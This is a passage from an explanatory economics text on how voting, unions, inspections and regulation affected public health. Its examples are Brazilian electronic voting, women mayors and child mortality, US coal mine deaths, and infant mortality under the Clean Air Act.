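In *Free or fair elections?* (2020), the economist Rodrigo Schneider tried to separate the two changes. He argues that electronic voting prevented fraud in the count but made it more attractive to have people vote more than once. As evidence, he reports that the number of registered voters grew faster in municipalities with machines. However, Fujiwara found no difference at the cutoff in registered voters as a share of the population. The cheating Schneider describes does not involve tampering with the machines, and The Brazilian Report notes that the machines have had no documented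 case of fraud in 16 nationwide votes.

Schneider concludes that making more poor people's votes count does not necessarily raise public spending, and that elections must also be fair before politicians answer to voters. His earlier work, the doctoral dissertation *Essays in public policy and social outcomes in Brazil* (2018), gave more support to the idea that easier voting alone raises spending. It found that each additional percentage point of valid votes raised municipal health spending by 1.42 per cent, which would imply an increase of about 17 per cent from the 12-point jump at the cutoff.

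Federal money may have contributed to such an increase. Schneider, Athias and Bugarin (2020), in *Electronic voting and public spending*, studied the grants that members of Congress can direct to particular municipalities. According to Lagaras and colleagues, places with voting machines received 76 per cent more in these grants.

These disagreements mostly concern municipal budgets, so they do not overturn Fujiwara's result for the states, but they do affect how to interpret it. His estimates measure the effect of the machines as a whole, and part of that effect may have come from politicians losing the ability to change the count. In the factory model, simpler voting and a more secure count would both raise w, the weight on people's losses. A government that simplified its ballots might not repeat Brazil's results if its officials could still falsify the totals.

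### Women in office

Voters can influence health policy by making existing politicians behave differently or by electing different ones. Fujiwara could not separate these effects, because the machines changed both whose votes counted and who won. In *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015 to see whether fewer children under five died when more women held office.

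A municipality's child mortality was lower when it had a woman as mayor than when it did not, after adjusting for changes in income, education and access to running water. It was also lower where women held at least a fifth of the seats in the state legislature or in the state's delegation to the lower house of Congress.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret. Hessel and colleagues give the difference for mayors as 0.027 percentage points, which would mean about 0.3 fewer deaths per thousand births. Elsewhere, they treat a coefficient of 0.01 as a 1 per cent change. On that reading, having a woman as mayor would be associated with about 2.7 per cent fewer deaths, or 0.4 to 0.7 fewer per thousand births at the rates of the time.

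On either reading, women mayors explain very little of Brazil's overall fall in deaths among young children. Mortality in this group fell from 25.1 to 13.6 per thousand births in these municipalities over the period, while the share of municipalities with a woman as mayor rose only from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent. That increase would account for well under 1 per cent of the fall.

No rule like the 40,500-voter cutoff determined which municipalities elected women. A municipality might elect a woman as mayor because its voters had come to care more about children's health, and those voters might have pressed a male mayor to spend more on it too. After adjusting for social conditions, Hessel and colleagues found no difference in earlier mortality trends between municipalities that elected a woman and those that never did. This makes the association more credible but does not rule out a change in voters'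 priorities around the time of the election.

After women were elected, coverage also widened for the Family Health Programme and Bolsa Família, which pays poor families a monthly benefit if their children attend school and have health checks. But adjusting for coverage of both programmes only slightly weakened the link between women in office and child deaths, so most of the link must have another explanation. Hessel and colleagues cite a study with a stronger design in which municipalities that elected women mayors had more prenatal care and less corruption, so better management of existing services could be part of the reason.

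## Unions, inspectors and deaths in American coal mines

Workers can press for safer workplaces by voting, but also by striking, bargaining through a union or calling in a government inspector. American coal mining has an unusually long record of deaths, so it can be used to judge these methods. The table shows averages of the official figures in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines.

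| Years | Miners | Deaths a year | Deaths a year per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–10 | 681,000 | 2,658 | 3.9 |
| 1926–30 | 700,000 | 2,178 | 3.1 |
| 1936–40 | 558,000 | 1,265 | 2.3 |
| 1946–50 | 486,000 | 871 | 1.8 |
| 1964–68 | 144,000 | 253 | 1.8 |
| 1975–79 | 240,000 | 137 | 0.6 |
| 1996–2000 | 120,000 | 34 | 0.3 |
| 2021–25 | 65,000 | 10 | 0.15 |

American coal mine deaths peaked at 3,242 in 1907, and there were eight in 2025. Part of the fall is because there are fewer miners, but at the 1906–10 death rate, today's workforce would still have about 254 deaths a year.

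A miner's risk of death was about the same in the late 1960s as in the late 1940s, although Americans had become much richer. It then fell by two-thirds in about ten years. These rates are not adjusted for hours worked, and since 1973 they have included office workers, which makes the later rates look slightly lower.

### Disasters, a strike and two federal laws

Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, dates the start of state mine safety regulation to 1869 and notes that large employers often had considerable influence over reform. Federal action tended to follow disasters. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 350 people, and in 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study mine safety. A 1941 law let federal inspectors enter coal mines, but they could not yet force owners to correct the dangers they found.

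In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, also in West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Three months later about 40,000 miners in the state went on strike without their union leaders' approval. They wanted compensation for black lung, an incurable disease caused by breathing coal dust. *A Scourge Returns*, a history of the disease in Appalachia, credits the strike for the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which Congress passed in December 1969.

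The Act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine. It also limited dust and compensated miners disabled by black lung. Owners had to pay a fine for every violation, and knowing and wilful violations became crimes.

Two more disasters preceded the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. A fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 miners in 1972, and explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people in 1976, including three federal inspectors. The act put coal and other mines under one law and moved enforcement to the Department of Labor, where Congress created MSHA.

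Miners' protests probably helped to produce these laws, but it is harder to show that the laws saved lives. *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (Lewis-Beck and Alford, 1980) analysed death rates before and after each federal law and concluded that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced them. With this method, the estimated effect of a law can include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

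Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, raised this objection and instead measured enforcement directly, by the fines and work stoppages inspectors imposed. They tried more than 200 versions of their statistical model. Only one showed that stricter enforcement in a mine's district clearly reduced injuries, and chance could easily produce one such result in 200. They calculated that miners and people like them would gain more years of life if the government moved a quarter of MSHA's enforcement budget to programmes such as heart disease screening. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* also argues that no reliable evidence shows the 1977 Act made mines safer.

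Kniesner and Leeth's result concerns additional enforcement, because inspectors already visited every underground mine in the study at least once a quarter. One more fine may achieve little at a mine that already follows most of the rules, even if the rules and regular inspections prevent many deaths.

### Union and non-union mines

The main miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, has campaigned for safety since it adopted its first constitution in 1890. Its local safety committees inspect mines themselves, accompany federal inspectors and train miners. Under the union's contract with coal operators, a committee can shut down a dangerous section of a mine.

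In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union underground mines between 1993 and 2010, using records from 2,645 mines. She adjusted for factors such as mine size, age, location, productivity and mining method. The table gives her main estimates.

| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as strains | +35% |
| All injuries | +15% |
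| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns | −24% |
| Deaths | −65% |

The last two estimates have wide margins of error. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and from 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The interval for deaths is so wide partly because there were only 353 deaths, 75 in union mines and 278 in non-union ones.

Union mines recorded fewer deaths but more injuries. Morantz attributes this mismatch to reporting bias. Non-union miners may not report a sore back for fear that their employer will punish them, while union miners may report even minor or doubtful injuries. Serious injuries, such as a crushed hand, are much harder to hide, and deaths are almost impossible to hide.

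Suppose 100 strains and 10 fractures occur at a non-union mine, and 80 strains and 8 fractures at a union mine of the same size. Miners report every fracture, but they report half of the strains at the non-union mine and 90 per cent at the union mine. The records show 60 injuries at the non-union mine and 80 at the union mine, although the union mine is 20 per cent safer. If reporting bias works this way, union mines should compare better on injuries that are harder to hide. Morantz's estimates show this pattern.

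A harder problem is that miners do not join unions at random. Most earlier researchers thought dangerous workplaces were more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. But Morantz acknowledges that owners who spend little on safety might also be the best at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are. She also could not adjust for miners' experience or pay, which union officials and others in the industry told her were higher in union mines.

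Following the same mine as it gains or loses a union helps control for lasting differences between mines. Among the 164 mines that changed status and had enough data, deaths were about 62 per cent lower during the union years. Traumatic injuries were only about 10 per cent lower, which could be chance. Morantz places little weight on these figures because more than half of the mines went through another major change, such as a new owner or a collapse in production, at about the time their union status changed.

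The benefit was concentrated in large mines. In the largest quarter of mines, unions were associated with 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 69 per cent fewer deaths, while in the smallest quarter there was no sign of fewer traumatic injuries. Small mines may have too few union members to run an active safety committee. However, the union mines in the largest quarter employed about twice as many people on average as the non-union ones, so mine size could explain part of the difference in injuries and deaths.

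### The missing effect in the 1970s and 1980s

Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as non-union mines. Injury reporting before 1978 was so poor that missing reports from non-union mines could explain some of these results. A study of 1978 covered only 213 mines in parts of Kentucky and Virginia. The National Research Council found fewer deaths in union mines between 1978 and 1980, but the difference disappeared once it accounted for mine size.

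Old methods probably do not fully explain the earlier findings. When Morantz applied a method similar to that of the 1978 study to her own data, she still found a benefit from unions. The difference in traumatic injuries between union and non-union mines was also small in her data from 1993 to 1998, then grew to more than 30 per cent. Unions may therefore have done little to prevent serious injuries until the 1990s.

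Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that the union needed time to train people. There were 414 coal strikes in 1978, and conflict on that scale made it hard to cooperate on safety. After its leadership changed in 1982, the union spent more on training its safety committees. One official told Morantz that it can take a generation to build a strong safety culture.

Inspectors also spent more time at union mines, but this explanation fits the results less well because the extra time was greatest at small mines, while the benefit from unions was greatest at large ones.

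If Morantz is right about the timing, miners had won strong federal laws decades before their local unions made a measurable difference. The effect may also have existed earlier and then faded, since William Boal's study of American coal mining between 1897 and 1929 found that unions reduced fatal accidents.

### Narrow union victories

Close union elections are a better way to account for workers choosing whether to unionise. When workers in an American company seek a union, the National Labor Relations Board can hold a vote, and the union wins the right to represent them if it gets more than half of the votes.

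Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, used regression discontinuity to compare workplaces where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost. Their sample covered 31,052 workplaces that held elections between 1985 and 2009. The data come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety rules at most private workplaces outside mining, as MSHA does in mines.

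A narrow union victory led to about 7 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. The whole increase came from inspections that followed complaints, and the number that OSHA planned itself did not change. When inspectors came, a union representative was about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany them. Inspectors also cited more violations. Penalties rose by about $139 a year per workplace, though this estimate is less certain.

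This suggests that unions help workers use legal rights they already have. Before the elections, union representatives attended only 2 per cent of inspections, and Sojourner and Yang conclude that workers without a union rarely use their right to take part in them.

The number of elections jumps at the 50 per cent line when it should change smoothly, which weakens the comparison. Companies and unions may have used legal challenges to alter the closest results. But the two groups of workplaces had similar inspections, penalties and injuries before the vote, and the findings changed little when the closest elections were excluded. The extra enforcement appeared only where unions won between 50 and 55 per cent of the vote, which is also puzzling. Unions with more support may be able to settle safety problems with managers directly, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

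The effect on injuries and deaths is unclear. The estimate shows more injuries after a union victory, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data include only about a quarter to a third of workplace deaths, and a union may make injuries more likely to be reported to OSHA. An earlier version, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (Sojourner 2014), concluded that either unions had little effect on deaths or the data were too poor to detect one. A 2018 study by Ling Li, Shawn Rohlin and Perry Singleton also compared close elections, with better accident data, and found no effect on accident rates.

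### Inspections chosen by lottery

Unions can make work safer by bringing in more inspectors only if inspections prevent injuries. Simply comparing injury rates before and after an inspection is misleading, because inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident, and its injury rate would probably have fallen back towards normal without an inspection.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more in the inspected group, with a margin of error from about 2 to 18 per cent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The study measured injuries by insurance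 claims because inspectors often make companies keep fuller injury logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

A Department of Labor review rated this evidence only "moderate". The agency picked the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it picked from and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

A larger federal programme came closer to a true experiment, because OSHA used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. This probably understates the effect of inspections, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected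 and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected later.

The same researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), later found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most.

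Together with Sojourner and Yang's result, this suggests why studies of unions often find no effect on injuries. Seven extra inspections per 1,000 workplaces would prevent about 17 serious injuries. If those 1,000 workplaces were as dangerous as the ones in the federal lottery, they would have more than 5,000 such injuries a year, so the reduction would be about 0.3 per cent. No study of this kind could detect such a small change. If unions reduced deaths in coal mines by anything like 65 per cent, they must have done it mostly in ways other than extra inspections, such as training miners and closing dangerous sections.

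Inspections may also work partly by giving owners information. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his evidence to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that each California inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. That estimate depends on executives' guesses about the indirect costs of injuries. If it is roughly right, some owners had overlooked safety measures that would have paid for themselves, and they needed advice as much as pressure.

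### Higher pay for dangerous work

Employers might also have made mines safer without unions or laws, to save on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Miners demand more of this extra pay as they grow richer, which makes safety equipment a better investment for the owner.

Suppose a mine employs 500 people, and stronger roof supports would cut each miner's yearly risk of death from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The supports cost $1 million a year. If each miner would accept $1,000 a year less in wages for the lower risk, the owner would save only $500,000 a year and would not buy them. If richer miners would each give up $4,000, the owner would save $2 million and would buy them, even without a strike or a new law.

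The Cato Institute accepts that this incentive can fail when workers do not know the risks or have few employers to choose from. Both problems were common in coal mining. Many miners lived in isolated towns with few other jobs, and because black lung develops over years, a new miner could not easily tell which employer's dust was the most dangerous.

The history of black lung gives the wage explanation little support. In the early 1970s about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years had the disease. It became much rarer after the 1969 Act limited dust, but in the early 2000s doctors began to see more severe cases again, which rising incomes alone would not predict.

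Legislation also gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents, even if their workers could not bargain for higher pay. FindLaw notes that nearly every state created a system of compensation for workplace accidents between 1911 and 1920, and these systems changed what accidents cost employers.

The timing of the fall in deaths gives a rough test of whether rising incomes were enough to make mining safer. If they were, the death rate should have fallen between the late 1940s and the late 1960s, unless new machinery made mining more dangerous and hid the improvement. The sharp fall came after the 1969 Act, from about 1.8 deaths per 1,000 miners in the late 1960s to just under 1.0 in 1972. Coal companies nearly doubled their workforce during the 1970s, and competition for miners might have forced them to offer safer jobs, but most of that hiring came after 1973, when the death rate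 had already dropped.

### Machines in place of miners

Machines also reduced deaths simply because fewer people had to work underground. This cannot explain the 1970s, when deaths fell by almost half even as the number of miners grew, but it mattered a great deal later. According to MSHA figures, American mines produced about a third more coal with about a third fewer miners in 2007–09 than in 1984–86, and yearly deaths fell from 94 to 28. If the risk to each miner had stayed the same, the smaller workforce would have reduced yearly deaths to about 61, accounting for half of the total fall.

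The other half came from a lower risk per miner, and better machines could explain part of that. Nobody appears to have estimated how much laws, technology and wages each contributed to the long decline. The economists Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues credit government regulation, technological change and a general emphasis on safety, without separating their effects.

Some recent evidence suggests that mine owners gave up output for safety. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that accident rates and productivity in underground mines both fell between 2000 and 2014, while penalties increased. If labour-saving machines had been the main reason accidents fell, each miner should have produced more coal. Something else, such as thinner or deeper coal seams, could explain some of the fall in productivity.

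In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia led to the deaths of 12 miners, and later that year Congress increased the maximum fines. Coal mine fines rose from $27 million in the 2006 fiscal year to $121 million in 2008, and average inspection time per mine rose from 162 to 219 hours. The death rate per hour worked was about half as high in 2011–15 as in 2001–05. Industry representatives agreed that stricter enforcement had contributed to the decline, according to Claims Journal's *Near Record Low Worker Deaths for U.S. Coal Mines* (2014). But many mines in Appalachia had also closed, and those may have been more dangerous than the mines that stayed open.

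### Inspection and union coverage by 2025

The United States had 886 coal mines in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half as many as in 2011. Inspectors spent an average of 224 hours at each, compared with 258 in 2011 and 114 in 1984. Fines had fallen to $29 million, mainly because there were fewer mines, but also because the average fine per mine was lower. The death rate per hour worked has hardly changed over the past decade, though there are so few deaths that a single accident can noticeably change the rate for a year.

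Deaths across all types of mining rose from 28 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026), but Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026) reports that injuries per hour worked reached a ten-year low. As in Morantz's study, deaths are the more reliable measure because employers can leave minor injuries unreported, but a change of five deaths could easily be due to chance.

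Union coverage has shrunk much more than inspection. In Morantz's data, the share of underground mines with a union fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010. Because union mines were larger, they may still have employed about a quarter of underground miners in 2010. MSHA's yearly safety statistics do not separate union from non-union mines, so the difference in deaths since 2010 is hard to track.

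Growing union membership cannot explain why mining became safer after the early 1990s. Non-union miners still benefit from the four inspections a year that the 1969 strikers helped to win. But they have no union contract that lets a safety committee close a dangerous section before the inspector arrives.

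## Air pollution and the Clean Air Act in the United States

Most people who breathe a factory's smoke don't work there, so they can't strike, as coal miners could, to withhold labour the owners need. Nor can they buy clean air individually. Pritchett and Lewis found only a weak link between countries' incomes and their exposure to air pollution, yet American air became much cleaner after 1970 while the economy grew.

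### The environmental Kuznets curve

Economists who expect growth to clean the air often appeal to the environmental Kuznets curve, the claim that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, peaks, and then falls as the country grows richer. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for income inequality. One common explanation is the income effect. *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us* describes the theory that a clean environment is a luxury good, so people will give up other consumption for it only once they are fairly rich.

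The best-known evidence comes from *Economic Growth and the Environment*, a 1995 article by the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger that compared national income with readings from monitoring stations around the world. In *Income, inequality, and pollution*, Torras and Boyce (1998) count 12 of Grossman and Krueger's 14 measures of air and water pollution as following the curve. Most of them peaked at incomes below $8,000 a head.

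Growth can affect pollution by increasing total output, by changing what a country produces, or by changing how much pollution each product causes. Suppose a country makes 50 units of steel, each causing 2 tonnes of smoke, and 50 units of services, which cause none, so it emits 100 tonnes. Output then doubles, and steel's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. It now makes 80 units of steel and emits 160 tonnes, even though its economy has shifted towards services. To bring pollution below 100 tonnes, it has to cut the smoke from each unit of steel by more than 37.5 per cent, make fewer than 50 units of steel, or import steel instead, which moves the smoke to another country.

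Grossman and Krueger thought government policy was the strongest link between income and cleaner air. In their account, richer citizens demanded stricter standards, and governments adopted and enforced them. Grossman and Krueger warned that "there is no reason to believe the process is an automatic one". Their explanation for the most cited evidence that growth cleans the air therefore depends on political voice.

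### Rights, literacy and the shape of the curve

Torras and Boyce asked whether pollution falls because people become richer or because those who suffer from it gain power. They assume that governments choose the level of pollution that maximises the sum of pᵢ·bᵢ, where bᵢ is person i's net benefit from the polluting activity and pᵢ is that person's power. If everyone has equal power, the result is the same as in an ideal cost-benefit analysis. If the people who profit have more power than the people who fall ill, pollution is too high. The factory model works the same way, with w as the residents' power relative to the owners'.

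Nobody can measure power directly, so Torras and Boyce used literacy, income inequality, and a 12-point scale of political rights and civil liberties as proxies. They added these to a comparison of income with seven indicators: five pollution readings from 1977 to 1991, access to safe water, and access to sanitation. In countries with incomes below $5,000 a head, more rights were associated with better results on all five pollution readings. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, compared with an average reading of 33. Higher literacy in these countries was associated with better results on four of the seven indicators. With the three proxies included, income no longer had a statistically significant relationship with smoke or heavy particles.

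The results for income inequality were mixed. Among poorer countries, those with more inequality had more sulphur dioxide and smoke but fewer heavy particles, and Torras and Boyce themselves distrusted the inequality data. The link between rights and pollution was weaker in richer countries.

A larger problem is that the study used only one rights score per country, from 1995, so it could not test whether the air improved when a country gained rights. A country that became a democracy in 1990 counts as free even for its readings from the 1980s. The 1,188 sulphur dioxide readings also come from at most 42 countries, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Freer countries may have had cleaner air for other reasons, and China later cleaned much of its urban air without competitive elections.

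*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson) comes closer to the right test because it follows the same monitoring stations over time. After adjusting for income and trade, sulphur dioxide fell by about 3 micrograms, from an average of about 49, when a country rose one point on a ten-point democracy index. Some of this drop could reflect other changes that came with democracy, such as the closure of old heavy industry in Eastern Europe.

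Harbaugh and colleagues' main finding was that the curve itself is fragile. After Grossman and Krueger used its records, the monitoring network corrected them and added ten years of data. The old data contained duplicates, including 76 of the 488 smoke readings. For the sulphur dioxide readings that could be matched most confidently, the correlation between the old and new figures was only 0.75.

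With the corrected data for the same cities and years, sulphur dioxide no longer rose with income to a peak at about $4,000 and then fell. Instead, it fell at first, began to rise at about $7,000, and fell again at about $14,000. Smoke still had a single peak, but the income at which it occurred varied widely with the method. When the United States and Canada were excluded, sulphur dioxide fell steadily as income rose, but in those two countries alone it rose with income after adjusting for the general downward trend over time. The margins of error were wide enough to fit a curve that rises, falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

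Even in Torras and Boyce's version of the curve, sulphur dioxide peaks at an income of about $3,900 a head, falls until about $15,400 and then rises again. Several countries had already passed $15,400.

Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that the data support neither the claim that growth makes the air cleaner in the long run nor the claim that it makes the air dirtier. It is easy to find a country where some pollutant fell while the economy grew. Since the pollutant must have risen earlier, its history will look like a Kuznets curve whatever made it fall. Identifying the cause requires evidence about particular policies.

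### Congress and the county limits

*Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Chay and Greenstone, 2003) reports that before 1970 the federal government left air pollution mostly to the states, few of which regulated it strictly. Voters could already put pressure on state governments, so a lack of votes does not explain the weak regulation. But a state that acted alone risked losing factories to its neighbours and could do nothing about smoke that blew in from across the border, and a national law removed both problems.

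Public pressure for a clean air law was unusually strong in 1970. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April. President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the 1972 election, competed to offer the stronger policy. The House passed its bill by 374 votes to 1, and the Senate passed its own by 73 to 0. Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 31 December.

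Americans were also richer in 1970 than any earlier generation, so the income effect may explain why so many of them wanted cleaner air. If so, income and political voice worked together, as in the factory model, because Congress imposed the public's demand on factory owners. The law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare places where more or fewer people had a say in passing it. The evidence that voters brought about the law is therefore historical, and weaker than the evidence of its effects.

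The Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants. For airborne particles, a county broke the limit if its average concentration for the year exceeded 75 micrograms per cubic metre, or if its second-highest daily concentration exceeded 260. Each state had to write a plan to bring its counties under the limits. In a county over the limit, the plan set emission ceilings for every major source of pollution, and any plant making a large investment had to install the best available equipment. In a county under the limit, large new projects needed only cheaper and less effective equipment, and existing plants faced almost no rules. The EPA had to approve every plan and step in where a state failed to enforce the standards.

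Regulators later added trading schemes, in which the government caps total emissions and lets companies buy and sell the right to emit. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues conclude in *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* that these schemes reduced emissions more, and at lower cost, than conventional rules. Lower costs may also make voters more willing to accept the rules, as with Victorian sewers.

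### Infant deaths in the first year of the limits

The county rules created a natural experiment, because a plant in a county at 80 micrograms faced strict limits while a similar plant in a county at 70 did not. Chay and Greenstone studied 501 counties, which accounted for more than 60 per cent of American births. They compared how counties over and under the limit changed between 1971 and 1972, the first year of enforcement.

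Before the law took effect, particle levels followed similar trends in the two groups. Between 1971 and 1974 they fell by 20 micrograms in the regulated counties and by 3 in the others. Two-thirds of the regulated counties' reduction came in the first year. A reduction this fast is plausible because manufacturers' sales of electrostatic precipitators, which remove particles from smoke, doubled in 1971.

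Infant deaths also fell faster in the regulated counties in 1972, by about 82 more per 100,000 births than in the other counties. This amounts to roughly 1,300 fewer deaths in one year. A 1 per cent fall in particles seems to have reduced infant deaths by about 0.5 per cent. Most of the babies saved would otherwise have died in their first month, which suggests that the mother's exposure during pregnancy may matter, although birth weights hardly changed.

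Several checks support the result. Among counties with particle levels between 60 and 90 micrograms, those above and below the limit were similar in income, mothers' characteristics and earlier death rates. The effect was larger in these counties than in the full sample. No jump appeared at the limit between 1969 and 1970, before the Act existed. Infant deaths from accidents and homicide, which clean air should not affect, did not follow the fall in particles.

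A simple comparison of clean and dirty counties would have missed the effect of air pollution on infant deaths. In the 1972 data, dirtier counties tended to have slightly fewer infant deaths once Chay and Greenstone adjusted for other differences. This seems to be because the air in regulated counties had just improved suddenly but was still dirtier than in the other counties.

The figure of 1,300 may be too high. The estimates imply that cleaner air accounts for the entire fall in infant mortality in these counties between 1971 and 1972. But infant deaths had been falling every year, including years when particle levels hardly changed, so medicine and other causes probably contributed in 1972 too. Some of the relative gain had also disappeared by 1974, partly because the mix of mothers in the regulated counties changed. When Chay and Greenstone looked only at the 120 counties closest to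 the limit, with particle levels between 65 and 85 micrograms, the estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

The same economists found a similar relationship when they studied the recession of 1981–82 instead of the regulations (Chay and Greenstone 1999, *The Impact of Air Pollution on Infant Mortality*). Factories cut production much more in some counties than in others, and infant deaths fell most where the air improved most. The later paper estimates that there were about 2,500 fewer infant deaths in total between 1980 and 1982.

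The timing of the fall in US air pollution is evidence against the idea that growth cleaned the air by itself. Average particle levels fell from 95 micrograms in 1970 to about 60 in 1990, and almost all of the fall came in 1971–73 and 1980–82. New regulations explain most of the first drop, and a shrinking economy explains most of the second. Particle levels fell little further during the long expansion from 1983 to 1990. They did not rise again either, probably because the regulations kept growing output from making the air dirtier.

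### Why factory emissions fell after 1990

American factories produced much more in 2008 than in 1990, but emitted 60 per cent less of the most common air pollutants. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) examines how much output, trade, productivity and regulation each contributed to this change.

Records of 1,440 types of product, from steel wire to furniture, help explain why American factories' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, have fallen by almost half since 1990. If factories had kept the same mix of products and the same emissions per unit, their emissions would have risen by 20 to 30 per cent as output grew. Allowing for the actual change in the mix of products makes little difference to that estimate. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from making the same products with less pollution, rather than from giving up products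 such as steel and cement and buying them from China.

Trade, productivity and regulation could each have made production cleaner. To separate their effects, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which companies choose how much to spend on reducing pollution. The model replaces the dozens of overlapping rules that companies faced with a single hypothetical tax on each tonne emitted. The researchers calculated how high the tax would have to be to make companies behave as they actually did, and found that it more than doubled between 1990 and 2008. They then let one factor at a time change as it actually had, while holding the others at their 1990 levels.

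| What changes after 1990 | Nitrogen oxide emissions in 2008 compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| Foreign competition only | About 5% lower |
| American productivity only | Almost unchanged |
| Regulation only | Most of the actual fall of almost half |

The result for productivity is surprising because more productive factories emit less per unit of output. But they also use the workers and materials they save to produce more, and the extra output cancels most of the reduction in emissions. Changes in what consumers bought would, on their own, have raised emissions after 2000.

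This method is weak because it never observes the tax directly. If engineers had invented a cheaper filter and companies had installed it for reasons unrelated to regulation, the improvement could appear in the model as stricter regulation. Shapiro and Walker point to new rules that fit their estimate, such as a trading scheme for nitrogen oxides that began in the eastern states in 2003. They also ran the same calculation for carbon dioxide, which no federal rule limited in those years, and found that its imaginary tax stayed almost constant. This is a useful check, since a general improvement in efficiency would have reduced carbon dioxide too. It can't rule out progress in filters that catch only other pollutants, though companies would have had little reason to buy such filters without regulation.

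### Coal furnaces and cheap gas

Some of the worst American smoke disappeared before 1970 with much less help from government. In 1940 more than half of American homes burned coal for heat, and by 1970 only about 3 per cent did. New pipelines brought natural gas from Texas and neighbouring states to northern cities, and other households switched to oil. Families that gave up coal no longer had to shovel it or carry out the ashes, and their own homes stayed cleaner.

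The decline of coal heating is like the fuel-saving filter in the factory model, which the owners install even if w = 0. Growth and technology deserve most of the credit, because families needed money for new furnaces and the change required pipelines. Politics contributed in some places. St Louis restricted smoky coal in 1940, and Pittsburgh extended its smoke law to private homes in 1947. But coal heating also declined in cities without strict laws.

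Cheap gas did the same for power stations after about 2008, when new drilling methods lowered its price and electricity companies closed many coal plants. Gas produces far less soot and sulphur dioxide than coal, and roughly half as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. American carbon dioxide emissions from energy peaked in 2007 and were about a fifth lower by 2023. Subsidised wind and solar power also contributed to the fall, which happened although no federal limit on these emissions from existing power stations had taken effect.

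These improvements depended on polluters having an alternative that was better for them, not on pressure from the people who breathed the smoke. When gas is expensive, the incentive reverses, and an electricity company may burn more coal.

### Carbon dioxide and people without a vote

Soot does most of its damage within a few hundred miles of its source, so many of the people it harms can vote for the politicians who regulate it. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms the climate for centuries. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so most of the people its emissions harm are foreigners or have not been born yet. Torras and Boyce thought it plausible that governments would regulate pollution more strictly when the harm stays inside their borders.

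The factory model shows how much this could matter. Suppose b = 14 and k = 3, and the government gives full weight to its own residents. If they suffer all of the sickness, output is 3.5 and total sickness is about 6. If they suffer only a tenth of it and the government ignores the rest, the government acts as if w were 0.1. Output then rises to about 10.8 and total sickness to about 58, even though the voters are as powerful and as rich as before.

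American officials have had to choose such weights openly. Federal agencies have often assessed regulations using an estimate of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated it at roughly $50. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which reduced the figure to about $7.

Discounting counts later harms for less than present ones, so it gives less weight to people in the future. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 7 per cent as about 12 cents. There are good arguments for some discounting, since people in a hundred years will probably be richer, but they have no say in choosing the rate, even though it will affect them.

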